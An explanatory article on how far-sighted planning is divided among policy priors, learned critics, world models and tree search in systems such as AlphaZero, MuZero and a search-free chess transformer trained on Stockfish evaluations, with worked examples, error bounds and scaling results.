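# Where far-sighted planning sits in search systems guided by learned value models

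## What the question is, and the four parts of a searching system

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. Some of the best-known reinforcement learning systems also search, which means they generate possible continuations and compare where these lead before choosing a move. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, works this way. So does its successor MuZero, which plans with a learned model instead of the game's rules. Engineers have since added similar searches to language models, using a learned scorer to rank partial or finished answers.

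All these systems pick actions whose benefit may arrive many steps later. Foresight here means the degree to which a present choice depends on consequences many steps ahead, whether the system computes them when it chooses or has them stored from training. Foresight is hard to locate in such a system because each part can be short-sighted. One part may only pick the largest of a few numbers, in which case the foresight has to come from whatever produced those numbers.

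Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the division between search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, which paired a search function that looks ahead with an evaluation function that assigns a number to a board position. Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same two parts, with an evaluation function built largely by hand. AlphaZero and its relatives learn their evaluation functions from the outcomes of many games, so these functions can contain information about the distant future that no programmer supplied.

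### States, actions, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes it as a loop. A decision-maker, called the agent, is in some state, a description of the present situation, and takes an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent's control, responds with a single number, the reward, and a new state. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward can be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything before the end. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in every state.

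The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.6 per cent of its full value when γ is 0.9, and about 61 per cent when γ is 0.99. The discount factor sets a rough horizon beyond which rewards hardly affect the total. Plaat notes that board games usually need no discounting, so γ is 1 and a win on move 80 is worth as much as a win on move 8.

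An action with a high immediate reward can lead to a low return. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage and is running low on battery. Hovering over a crowd of users earns a lot of reward now, but the battery may run out and end the mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now but may earn more in total.

The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation, whose simplest form is v(s) = R + γv(s′), where R is the next reward and γv(s′) is the discounted value of the next state. When the outcome is uncertain, the right-hand side is averaged over the possibilities. The optimal value function gives the highest expected return that any policy could achieve from each state.

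*Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses this recursion to derive a result that the rest of the subject depends on. An agent with the optimal value function can make optimal long-run choices by looking only one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest sum of reward and discounted value of the next state. Computer scientists call such an agent greedy because it decides on local information alone. Its choices are still optimal in the long run because the value function already accounts for all possible future behaviour.

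### What each part contributes at the moment of choice

An AlphaZero-type system has four parts. One is the policy prior, a network output that assigns a probability to every available action before the search begins. A chess position often allows thirty or more legal moves, and the prior concentrates the search on a few of them. A program can also play without searching by choosing the move with the highest prior probability.

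The value network, or critic, predicts the eventual outcome from a given state. Search usually has to stop well before the end of the game, so it uses the critic's prediction in place of playing out the rest.

The world model is the set of rules or the learned function that gives the next state after an action, which neither network provides. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game as its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, distinguishes model-based reinforcement learning, which builds a model of the environment and plans with it, from model-free methods, which don't use one. It also warns that when engineers train the model separately from the planning, as in the traditional model-based approach, small errors in the model can compound as the plan gets longer. A world model doesn't rank the states it generates,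 so another part of the system has to score them.

Search combines the other three parts. It applies the model to one action after another, scores the states it reaches, and uses those scores to evaluate the actions available now. AlphaZero and MuZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations one simulation at a time. A selection rule chooses which actions each simulation follows by weighing the prior against the values found so far. The search budget is the number of simulations allowed per decision.

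In the methods that Plaat describes as actor-critic, the actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. Here, a myopic actor is a part that picks the action with the best immediate score and does no multi-step reasoning of its own. In the textbook, "myopic" instead describes an agent whose discount factor is 0, so its objective stops at the next reward. Because our sense concerns the actor's procedure rather than its objective, a myopic actor can still compare scores that estimate return over hundreds of steps. But a critic trained with a discount factor of 0 predicts only the next reward, so adding it to a myopic actor brings in no foresight.

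### One decision, worked through

Suppose an agent stands at a start state with two actions. "Left" pays 1 and ends the episode. "Right" pays 0, the step after it pays 0 again, and the third step pays 10 and ends the episode. There are no further decisions along the way. The discount factor is 0.9, so the return for "right" is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, against 1 for "left". (Exercise 3.22 of the Sutton and Barto chapter has a similar shape, with 1 now against 2 a step later in an endless loop; there the two options tie at a discount factor of 0.5.)

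A chooser that compares only immediate rewards goes left, since 1 beats 0. With an exact value function, the same chooser still considers one step and takes the larger number, but now it goes right. The state after "right" has a value of 9, because the 10 comes one step after the next reward, so the chooser computes 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for going right.

A search three steps deep reaches the reward of 10 through the world model and calculates a value of 8.1 without a value function. A search two steps deep fails without one, because every reward it reaches on the right is 0, but succeeds if a critic supplies the value 10 for the state where it stops. A policy prior trained on the results of earlier searches puts most of its probability on "right" and needs no look-ahead when choosing. Training a network to reproduce the results of search in one pass is called distillation.

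In the table, the final reward drops from 10 to 0 after training ends, so "left" becomes the better action. The world model is corrected to reflect this, but the networks are not retrained.

| Chooser | Score for "left" | Score for "right" | Choice | Choice after the 10 becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, rewards only | 1 | 0 | left | left |
| Two steps, rewards only | 1 | 0 | left | left |
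| Three steps, rewards only | 1 | 8.1 | right | left |
| One step plus value function | 1 | 8.1 | right | right (now wrong) |
| Policy prior, no search | none | none | right | right (now wrong) |

The two shallowest searches end up correct by luck. The other three rows show the difference between computed and stored foresight. The three-step search recomputes the consequences, so its choice changes as soon as the model is corrected. The value function and the prior store past results, which stay the same until further training replaces them.

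Most real systems mix the two. A search that stops early and uses a critic's estimate computes the near future and looks up the rest. Even the three-step search depends on something stored, because a model has to supply the transitions. If that model were a learned function with the old reward built in, the search would go on choosing "right". Foresight is computed when the system combines the steps at the time of the decision. A system can also store action values rather than just state values. An action-value function gives a number for each action directly, here 1 for "left" and 8.1 for "right", and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes it as caching the results of all one-step searches. An actor that has such a function needs no world model.

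### The relocation question

In the example, the actor contains no information about the 10. Removing the value function changes the choice from "right" to "left". The distant reward affects the choice only through one number, the 9. This raises the relocation question of whether adding a learned critic to a myopic actor removes far-sightedness from the system or only moves it into the critic.

In the toy case, with its exact value function, far-sightedness moves to the critic, but the critic does not plan either. It maps a state to a number, without comparing alternatives or following a sequence of actions. Its training did not require look-ahead either. In temporal-difference learning, which Plaat presents as perhaps the best-known way of learning values by sampling, each update shifts the value of a state towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose all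 values start at 0, each update moves a value all the way to its target, and the agent repeatedly takes the right-hand path. After the first trip, the last state before the end has a value of 10. After the second, the state before that one has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Information about the 10 moves back one step per trip, and no component ever processes three steps together.

So a system can act with foresight although every operation in it, in training and in use, spans a single step. Someone who reserves the word "planning" for look-ahead at the moment of choice will say that this system does not plan, and that is a defensible use of the word. It would be a mistake to go on to conclude that the system's choices ignore the distant future. For anyone who wants to inspect or limit far-sighted behaviour, the second point is the one with practical weight: an inspection confined to the actor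 would find only a comparison of two numbers. (Whether training a model on short-term reward keeps it short-sighted is a separate dispute.)

Learned critics are also never exact. The estimate for the state after "right" could fall from 9 to anything above 1.11 and the actor would still choose correctly, but there would be much less room for error if the options were closer in value. When the critic is unreliable, search can compensate by looking further ahead before relying on the critic's estimate. The balance between the parts therefore has to be measured, and it can differ between systems.

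### Four ways of locating foresight

In a trained network, researchers can't point to a number like the 9, so they have to infer where foresight is. They have four kinds of test for this.

Researchers can remove a part and measure what the system loses. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports such tests on MuZero, removing search from the learning targets, from the play that generates training data, or from the final evaluation. Performance is scaled so that 0 is a network with random initial weights and 1 is the full system. Search during training was the main source of MuZero's advantage over a baseline limited to one-step look-ahead. A removal test can show that a part matters and at what stage, but it cannot divide the credit between parts that can substitute for each other. Suppose the agent in the example has both a three-step search and an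 exact value function. It still goes right if either one is removed, so a careless reader might conclude that neither provides any foresight. Removing search during training also complicates the result, because it changes the networks, which learn from what the search produces.

Replacement is less disruptive, because researchers swap one part for a stand-in with known properties and the system still has all its parts. The stand-in can be a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising, or the true model in place of the learned one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) combines both swaps. Switching from the learned prior to a uniform one generally reduced performance more when the search ran on MuZero's learned model than when it ran on the true one, except in the Atari game Breakout. The paper suggests that the prior may also keep the search away from actions for which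 the learned model is inaccurate. Such comparisons show how much a part contributes relative to a neutral or perfect substitute. But with a uniform prior, the search also uses the learned model to evaluate actions it would otherwise have skipped, so the drop in performance depends on both the prior and the model and is hard to attribute to either alone.

A third approach is to look inside a network. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact, such as a later move, from the network's internal activity, or they alter that activity and check whether the chosen action changes. Only this approach directly tests whether a single pass through a network retrieves a stored answer or does some look-ahead of its own. A prior that outputs "right" might have memorised the start state, or it might represent the 10 and work back from it, and the output would be the same either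 way. A successful probe shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the network uses it. Altering the activity gives better evidence of use, although a result for one network on selected positions may not hold for others.

The simplest test is to vary the search budget. Performance at the lowest budget shows roughly what the networks can do without much search, and the improvement from there measures what additional search contributes when the system chooses an action. In the example, a search without a critic switches from "left" to "right" when its depth reaches three, while a search with an exact critic chooses "right" at every depth. So if performance stays flat as the budget grows, the networks may already have all the foresight the task requires, the task may require very little, or the search may be gaining nothing because its model or critic is poor. If performance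 rises, the extra simulations may be helping by reaching further ahead or merely by averaging out the critic's errors over more positions.

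## A chess network that looks only one move ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess player that works much like the earlier example of a one-step chooser with a value function. It scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without generating any continuations. The scores come from a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. The researchers trained it to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, which does use search. Since the actor only compares about thirty scores, any foresight in its play has to come from the critic.

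### Turning Stockfish's searches into training data

The team took 10 million games played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million distinct positions. For every legal move in every position, they ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds and recorded its estimate of the player's chances after that move. This gave them 15.3 billion action-values. Computing them one after another would have taken 8,864 days.

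Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted these to win percentages with a standard formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn converts to about 59 per cent, and three pawns to about 75 per cent. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the team recorded all such cases as 100 per cent.

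The network receives a text description of the position and one candidate move. It divides the range of win chances from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and outputs a probability for each. Training pushes these probabilities towards the bin that contains Stockfish's estimate. The largest version has 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. During play, the program runs the network once per legal move, averages the bins weighted by their probabilities, and picks the move with the highest average. The network is a critic that scores moves directly, so the program needs a list of legal moves but no world model.

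### Strength without search

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent is expected to score about 9 per cent of the available game points against them. The 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess in blitz, a fast form of chess. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level.

The network had not overtaken Stockfish, even though Stockfish's Lichess rating was only 2713 at the setting that produced the labels. Stockfish earned that rating mostly against other programs, and against programs the network was rated 2299. The team suggests several possible reasons for the lower rating. Humans often resign lost positions that programs play on, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The two pools of players also rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable.

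A tournament among the programs gives a better comparison. The table also includes AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. In the "value network" rows, these programs also score the position after each legal move and play the move that scores highest.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
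| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The large transformer acquired most of the strength of its teacher, Stockfish, but finished 412 points behind it. Comparisons between families are rough because the programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive as input. Within AlphaZero and Leela, where the network stays the same, search adds 478 and 440 points respectively.

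The puzzle results are more surprising. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds every move of the solution, and the transformer picks each move from scratch. It still nearly matched AlphaZero using search. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appear in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers.

A better critic improves one-step play further. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) changed how the network represents the relations between squares and trained it on games that an earlier network had played against itself using search. Their 240-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2385 when it scored the position after every legal move, compared with 2299 for the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues. It reached 2347 when it played the top move of its policy output, which takes a single pass through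 the network.

### Predicting values or imitating moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three 9-million-parameter networks, each trained to predict a different output of Stockfish on positions from 1 million games. The first predicted action-values, as above, and solved 83.3 per cent of the puzzles. The second predicted state-values and played by generating the position after each move and choosing the one that was worst for the opponent. It solved 77.5 per cent. The third predicted the move Stockfish would choose, which makes it a policy prior with no critic, and solved 65.7 per cent.

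Part of this difference comes from the amount of data, because a position has one state-value and one best move but about thirty action-values. When all three networks trained on 40 million examples each, the action-value and state-value networks played equally well within the margin of error, 252 and 264 Elo points above the imitator. The team mainly attributes this gap to the best-move labels, which don't distinguish between a second choice that is nearly as good and one that loses the queen. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap, but did not test this.

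### Why one step is enough when the values are exact

The textbook result mentioned earlier, that a one-step chooser with exact optimal values loses nothing, has a short proof.

Let v\*(s) be the optimal value of state s. Every complete plan consists of a first action and everything after it. Suppose action a earns the reward R(a) and leads to state s′. By definition, the best continuation from s′ is worth v\*(s′), however long and complicated it is. The best plan that starts with a is therefore worth

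R(a) + γv\*(s′).

A full planner chooses the first action with the largest total. A one-step chooser that knows v\* compares the same totals, so it chooses the same action or one that ties with it. If chance affects the next state, both average over the possibilities. The argument also holds in chess, where the best continuation means the best one against the strongest replies.

The same comparison happens at every later state. After n steps of such play,

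v\*(s₀) = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿv\*(sₙ).

The terms up to Rₙ are rewards that the agent has already received, and the last term is what it can still earn. When γ is below 1, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the agent eventually collects the full optimal return. Without discounting, the last term disappears only when the episode ends, which affects how the network behaves in winning positions.

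### What errors in the critic can cost

No trained critic is exact. Suppose its value for every state is within e of the true optimal value. In the worst case it overrates the state after a bad action by e and underrates the state after the best action by e. The chooser can then pick an action whose true total is 2γe below the best. Let L be the largest loss from any starting state. The bad choice costs at most 2γe, and the loss from the next state onwards is at most L, discounted by γ:

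L ≤ 2γe + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ).

Singh and Yee proved this result in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. They also covered critics that score actions directly, as the chess network does. The limit for these critics is slightly higher, at 2e/(1 − γ).

Search lowers the limit. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) gives a theorem that a search D steps deep, with a critic at the end, estimates values with an error of at most γᴰe. An agent that searches H steps in total takes one step to compare its actions and has H − 1 steps left to improve the value of each. Putting the reduced error γᴴ⁻¹e into the one-step bound gives

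L ≤ 2γᴴe / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit is about 1.98 for H = 1, 1.21 for H = 50 and 0.27 for H = 200. If the only reward is 1 for a win at the end, the loss can never exceed 1, so the limits for H = 1 and H = 50 add no information. The limit first falls below 1 at H = 69. A system that looks one step ahead would need a critic accurate to about 0.0005 for the formula to limit its loss to 0.1.

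The bound assumes that the search uses an exact model, covers every continuation to depth H and replans at every move. The error e is the largest error in any state, however rare. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, analysed an agent that carries out all H planned steps before replanning. With an exact model and a perfect search, their bound at H = 50 is only about 0.03, because the critic's error enters once every 50 steps. With an inexact model, they add a term for the model's errors that tends to grow with H, so looking further ahead can stop helping.

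The formula doesn't apply directly to chess, which has no discounting, because the limit is infinite at γ = 1. For a game in which the agent makes T moves, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most 2e per move, or 2Te in total. With e = 0.01 and 50 moves, the total is 1, which is the difference between certain defeat and a certain win. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a related limit of 2Tε/H for tasks of fixed length, where ε is the error added at each update of the values. If the length isn't fixed, the limit depends on how long the agent takes to finish. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) notes that such limits become infinite when a greedy agent might never reach the end.

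So the theory doesn't explain why the chess network is strong. Its worst case requires the errors to do the most harm possible at every move. An error that raises the scores of all moves in a position equally doesn't affect which move is chosen. Even in tiny problems, the actual loss can be far below the bound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a two-state example about replacing an engine, with γ = 0.9 and a value function that is wrong by up to 4.0. The bound allows a loss of 72.1, but the one-step chooser loses at most 2.3.

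### Won positions, repetitions and blunders

The network's strangest failure occurs when it is winning easily. All forced mates have the label 100 per cent, regardless of length, and several other moves may also fall in the top bin. In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could force mate in three moves but chose a check that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still have won, but the program keeps no plan from one move to the next, so it can switch between winning plans without completing any. A longer game also gives it more chances to make a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes drew or even lost such games.

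This can happen because, as the derivation above shows, a win in three moves and a win in five have the same value without discounting. An agent can therefore keep choosing moves that preserve a win without ever winning. A discount factor of 0.99 would separate the two wins, giving them values of about 0.98 and 0.96. But a discount factor low enough to strongly favour speed would also bring the value of distant wins close to zero, where small errors in the critic could obscure them.

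The team responded by bringing search back. If the five best moves all score above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays whichever of them Stockfish ranks highest. The games on Lichess therefore involved some search, but only once the network had already reached a winning position.

Repetition causes a different problem. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input describes the current board and almost nothing about earlier moves. The input is therefore not a complete state, and even a perfect critic couldn't use it to detect an approaching repetition. The team sets a move's score to 50 per cent if it would immediately complete the repetition, but the program still can't detect that an opponent is about to force one a few moves later.

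The network also makes ordinary tactical mistakes. Strong players who reviewed the games for the team found that, in most of its losses to other programs, a single blunder explained the result. In one game, the network gave a high score to a rook capture and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. One move later, the network's scores agreed with Stockfish's assessment. A search only a few plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) could have used the later, better estimate when choosing the earlier move.

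### Positions unlike the training data

A critic's stored results are only useful where they carry over to new positions. Chess960 has the same rules of movement and the same aim as standard chess, but it shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back rank, which makes memorised openings useless. The 9-million-parameter network's rating against programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

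In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this kind of generalisation more widely. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on the same Stockfish data, but to imitate the best move rather than predict values, so their results concern a policy prior. They removed every training position with extra pieces from pawn promotion, such as a third queen, or with one player's two bishops on same-coloured squares. They also let the network choose among all moves, legal or not.

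In unfamiliar positions, the network's moves were still mostly legal, but their quality fell sharply. On familiar test positions, all its moves were legal and 56 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. With extra pieces on the board, 97 per cent were legal but only 30 per cent matched. In artificial positions crowded with knights and rooks, the figures were 90 per cent and 2 per cent. Matching the first choice is a harsh standard in opening positions, where many moves are about equally good, but it is less harsh in these unfamiliar ones.

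The results in complete games were similar. In tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The Horde opponents used a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. But on Lichess, the network's ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so they too play worse in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

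Horde resembles the earlier example in which the reward of 10 became 0 after training. Black's objective has changed, but the network still has what it learned from standard chess. Even so, it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, because capturing pieces is useful in both games.

### Where the foresight came from

The critic learned its scores from Stockfish, which computed them by searching ahead and evaluating the positions it reached with a small neural network. The team did not give the transformer any search procedure or reward it for winning games, so the foresight in its play came from Stockfish's search. Because the critic stores the results of that search, the system is still far-sighted even though it does not search when choosing a move.

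When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish half a second per move for labelling instead of 50 milliseconds, the small network trained on those labels did no better, solving about 83 per cent of the puzzles instead of 84. At that size, the network appears to be limited by what it can learn from the labels rather than by how deeply Stockfish searched to make them.

Nearly all the puzzle positions were new to the network, so "stored" doesn't mean that it remembered each position. Ruoss and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Strong play alone can't establish that, since stored answers and internal look-ahead can produce the same output. With the number of parameters held constant, networks with 8 or more layers solved far more puzzles than those with 2 or 4. This would make sense if successive layers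 carried out successive steps of a calculation, but deeper networks often do better on tasks that involve no look-ahead, so the result is suggestive at most. Researchers have looked for such a calculation inside one of Leela's networks.

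## AlphaZero: how tree search and its networks share the work

AlphaZero learns only from its own searches, whereas the chess network learned its foresight from Stockfish's. Search improves on the network's first guesses, and training then stores the improvements in the network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced this loop for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and was given only the rules. AlphaZero applies nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well. Both programs search during training and play, so a distant consequence can affect a move through the tree, the critic or the prior.

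### One decision, step by step

A single network with two outputs supplies the prior and the value. The value ranges from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win) for the player to move. The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For each branch, it records the prior P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through it.

Each simulation begins with selection. The program follows the move with the highest score from the current position, does the same in the position that results, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The score comes from the PUCT rule:

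score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from position s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high prior, and shrinks the more the search visits a move. The prior dominates the score early in a search, and the average values dominate later.

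Next, the program expands the tree by adding the new position, and runs the network on it once. The network returns a prior for each legal move and a value for the position, which serves as the leaf evaluation. Each move starts with no visits and a Q of 0. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played the game out quickly from the leaf and used the result. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, so the critic's value is the only source of information about what happens after the leaf, unless the game has already ended there.

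Backup passes this value back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and including the value in the move's average. The value's sign flips at each turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

When the simulations run out, the program chooses by visit count rather than by Q, and in competitive play it picks the most visited move. A move with only one visit may have a high Q because of a single mistaken evaluation, which further visits would correct. The program also keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move and starts the next search from there, so it reuses some of its calculation. The chess transformer started afresh on every move.

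The look-ahead comes from repeating these operations, because each backup changes the averages that guide later simulations. No single operation looks far ahead. Selection is myopic because it only picks the largest of a few scores, and the rules of the game supply only the next position.

### A good move with a low prior

Suppose a position offers two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.95 and a value of 0.10. Move B is much better, with a value of 0.60, but its prior is only 0.05. The constant c is 1.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, every evaluation below a move returns that move's value.

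Until the search visits B, its Q stays at 0 and its score depends entirely on the prior. (Both scores are 0 at the very start; assume that the tie goes to A.) After n visits to A and none to B, the scores are

A: 0.10 + 1.25 × 0.95 × √n / (1 + n)

B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × √n

After 26 visits, A has the higher selection score, 0.324 to 0.319. After 27, B has the higher score, 0.325 to 0.320, so B gets the 28th simulation. That simulation adds the critic's value of 0.60 to the tree, and B then receives every simulation up to the 143rd, passing A in visits at the 55th.

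| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move played | B's share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | A | 0% |
| 50 | 27 | 23 | A | 46% |
| 100 | 27 | 73 | B | 73% |
| 800 | 66 | 734 | B | 92% |

With 25 simulations, the prior determines the choice, although the critic would have rated B far higher at any point. A one-step player like the one in the previous section would have evaluated each move once and chosen B, doing better with two evaluations than the search did with 25. This complicates the relocation question because far-sighted information in a critic affects a choice only if another part of the system selects the relevant position for the critic to evaluate. In AlphaZero, the prior largely controls that selection when the simulation budget is small.

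Evaluating every move once would keep the search from missing a strong move at the root, but doing so deeper in the tree takes much more computation. With 30 legal moves per position, there are 900 positions two plies ahead and 27,000 three plies ahead. A good prior lets the search skip nearly all of them, but the search can overlook a strong move for some time if the prior rates it too low.

How soon the search tries B also depends on the default value of 0 for unvisited moves. If A were worth −0.10, B's default value would be higher than A's, and the search would try B after 12 visits to A. If A were worth 0.50, it would take 99 visits. The search therefore follows the prior more closely when the prior's preferred move has a high estimated value.

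### How search results become the next prior

During training, AlphaGo Zero plays complete games against itself and runs a search for every move. For each position it saves π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + κ‖θ‖²

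The first term compares the network's value v with the result of the game. The second compares its prior p with the search's visit shares and is smallest when they match. The third, weighted by a small constant κ, discourages large parameters.

The second term distils the search result into the prior. In the example with 800 simulations, the old prior gave B 5 per cent and the target is 92 per cent. The term starts at about 2.75 and falls to about 0.28 if the network learns the target exactly. The prior then stores a preference that previously took at least 55 simulations to compute, so the next time this position occurs, the search tries B at once and can use its simulations on what follows.

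The critic learns foresight differently here than in the earlier temporal-difference example, where information about the reward of 10 moved back one step per trip. AlphaZero labels every position in a game with the game's final result, so a position 80 moves before the end gets the same kind of label as the last one. The labels are noisy, because a blunder on move 70 can change the label of a good position on move 20. They also reflect the result of play between two copies of the current program, which may differ from the result of perfect play.

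Silver and colleagues describe the whole loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. In AlphaZero, the search improves the policy, and the results of self-play provide the estimate of how good it is.

The loop can also reinforce a mistake. With 25 simulations, B receives no visits and its target is zero, so training pushes its prior below 5 per cent. If the prior fell to 1 per cent, the next search would need 217 visits to A before trying B. With 50 simulations, the program still plays A, but the target for B rises to 46 per cent, and the next search will probably find B. Learning depends on whether the search visits B at all, which happens well before B becomes the chosen move.

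AlphaGo Zero uses two methods in self-play to widen the range of moves and positions it explores. It mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that any move may be tried. It also chooses each of the first 30 moves of a game with probability proportional to visit count, instead of always playing the most visited move, which makes the positions more varied. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and AlphaZero ran 800.

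AlphaGo Zero's games from different stages of training show how much foresight the network adds when search is fixed at 1,600 simulations per move. After 3 hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 70 hours, it played balanced games with several battles at once. Human players learn early about ladders, forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training.

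### Removing the search, and changing the network

In Silver and colleagues' tournament, played at five seconds per move, the fully trained AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 Elo. Its raw network, which played the move with the highest prior and did no search, reached 3,055. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though ratings that far apart depend on a chain of intermediate opponents. The raw network still came close to the 3,144 rating of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

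Search doesn't account for all 2,130 points, because the raw-network player uses only the prior, so removing search also removed the critic. A one-step player that used the value output would better separate the contributions of search and the critic. In the chess tournament described earlier, AlphaZero lost only 478 points when it played without search but kept its critic. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the games and opponents differ, but the smaller loss suggests that the choice of baseline matters a great deal. The raw network's 3,055 rating also depends partly on search, since the network learned its prior by imitating searches.

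The AlphaGo Zero team ran the opposite test, keeping the search and changing the network. They trained four networks on the same set of self-play games and attached each to the same search. Replacing the older type of network with a residual network, a design that is easier to train at great depth, added over 600 Elo. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around 600 more, partly because a single network runs faster. Together, the two changes added about 1,200 Elo, compared with the 2,130 that AlphaGo Zero lost without its search and critic.

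AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish shows the same trade-off. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. At one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish at that time evaluated positions with a weighted sum of hand-designed features, which takes far less computation than running a large network. AlphaZero ran on specialised processors, so the ratio of nearly 900 to 1 doesn't measure general efficiency. But the result does show that a learned critic and prior can make up for a very large difference in the number of positions searched.

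The two programs also combine their evaluations differently. Stockfish uses minimax, which assumes the best reply at every turn and passes a single leaf's evaluation up to the root. If the critic badly overrates one leaf, that error can decide the move. AlphaZero averages over all the leaves below a move, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. If the errors were independent and typically about 0.2, the average over 100 leaves would be off by about 0.02. But the network may make the same error on neighbouring positions because they are similar, and averaging does not remove an error that every leaf shares.

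### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate at which foresight computed by tree search can substitute for foresight stored in the network. The agents played Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9×9 board, snapshots then played with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

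With each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the search compute. For example, if an agent needs 225 units of search compute per move to reach some rating, it would need about 15 units with ten times the training compute and about 1 unit with a hundred times. This tradeoff ends when the tree has shrunk to a single node and only the network's output remains.

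Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and suggests a reason why it doesn't. Search only has to improve the choice in the current position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might come up. On the other hand, an agent is trained once but searches on every move, so one that will play millions of games may use less compute overall if more of its foresight is in its networks.

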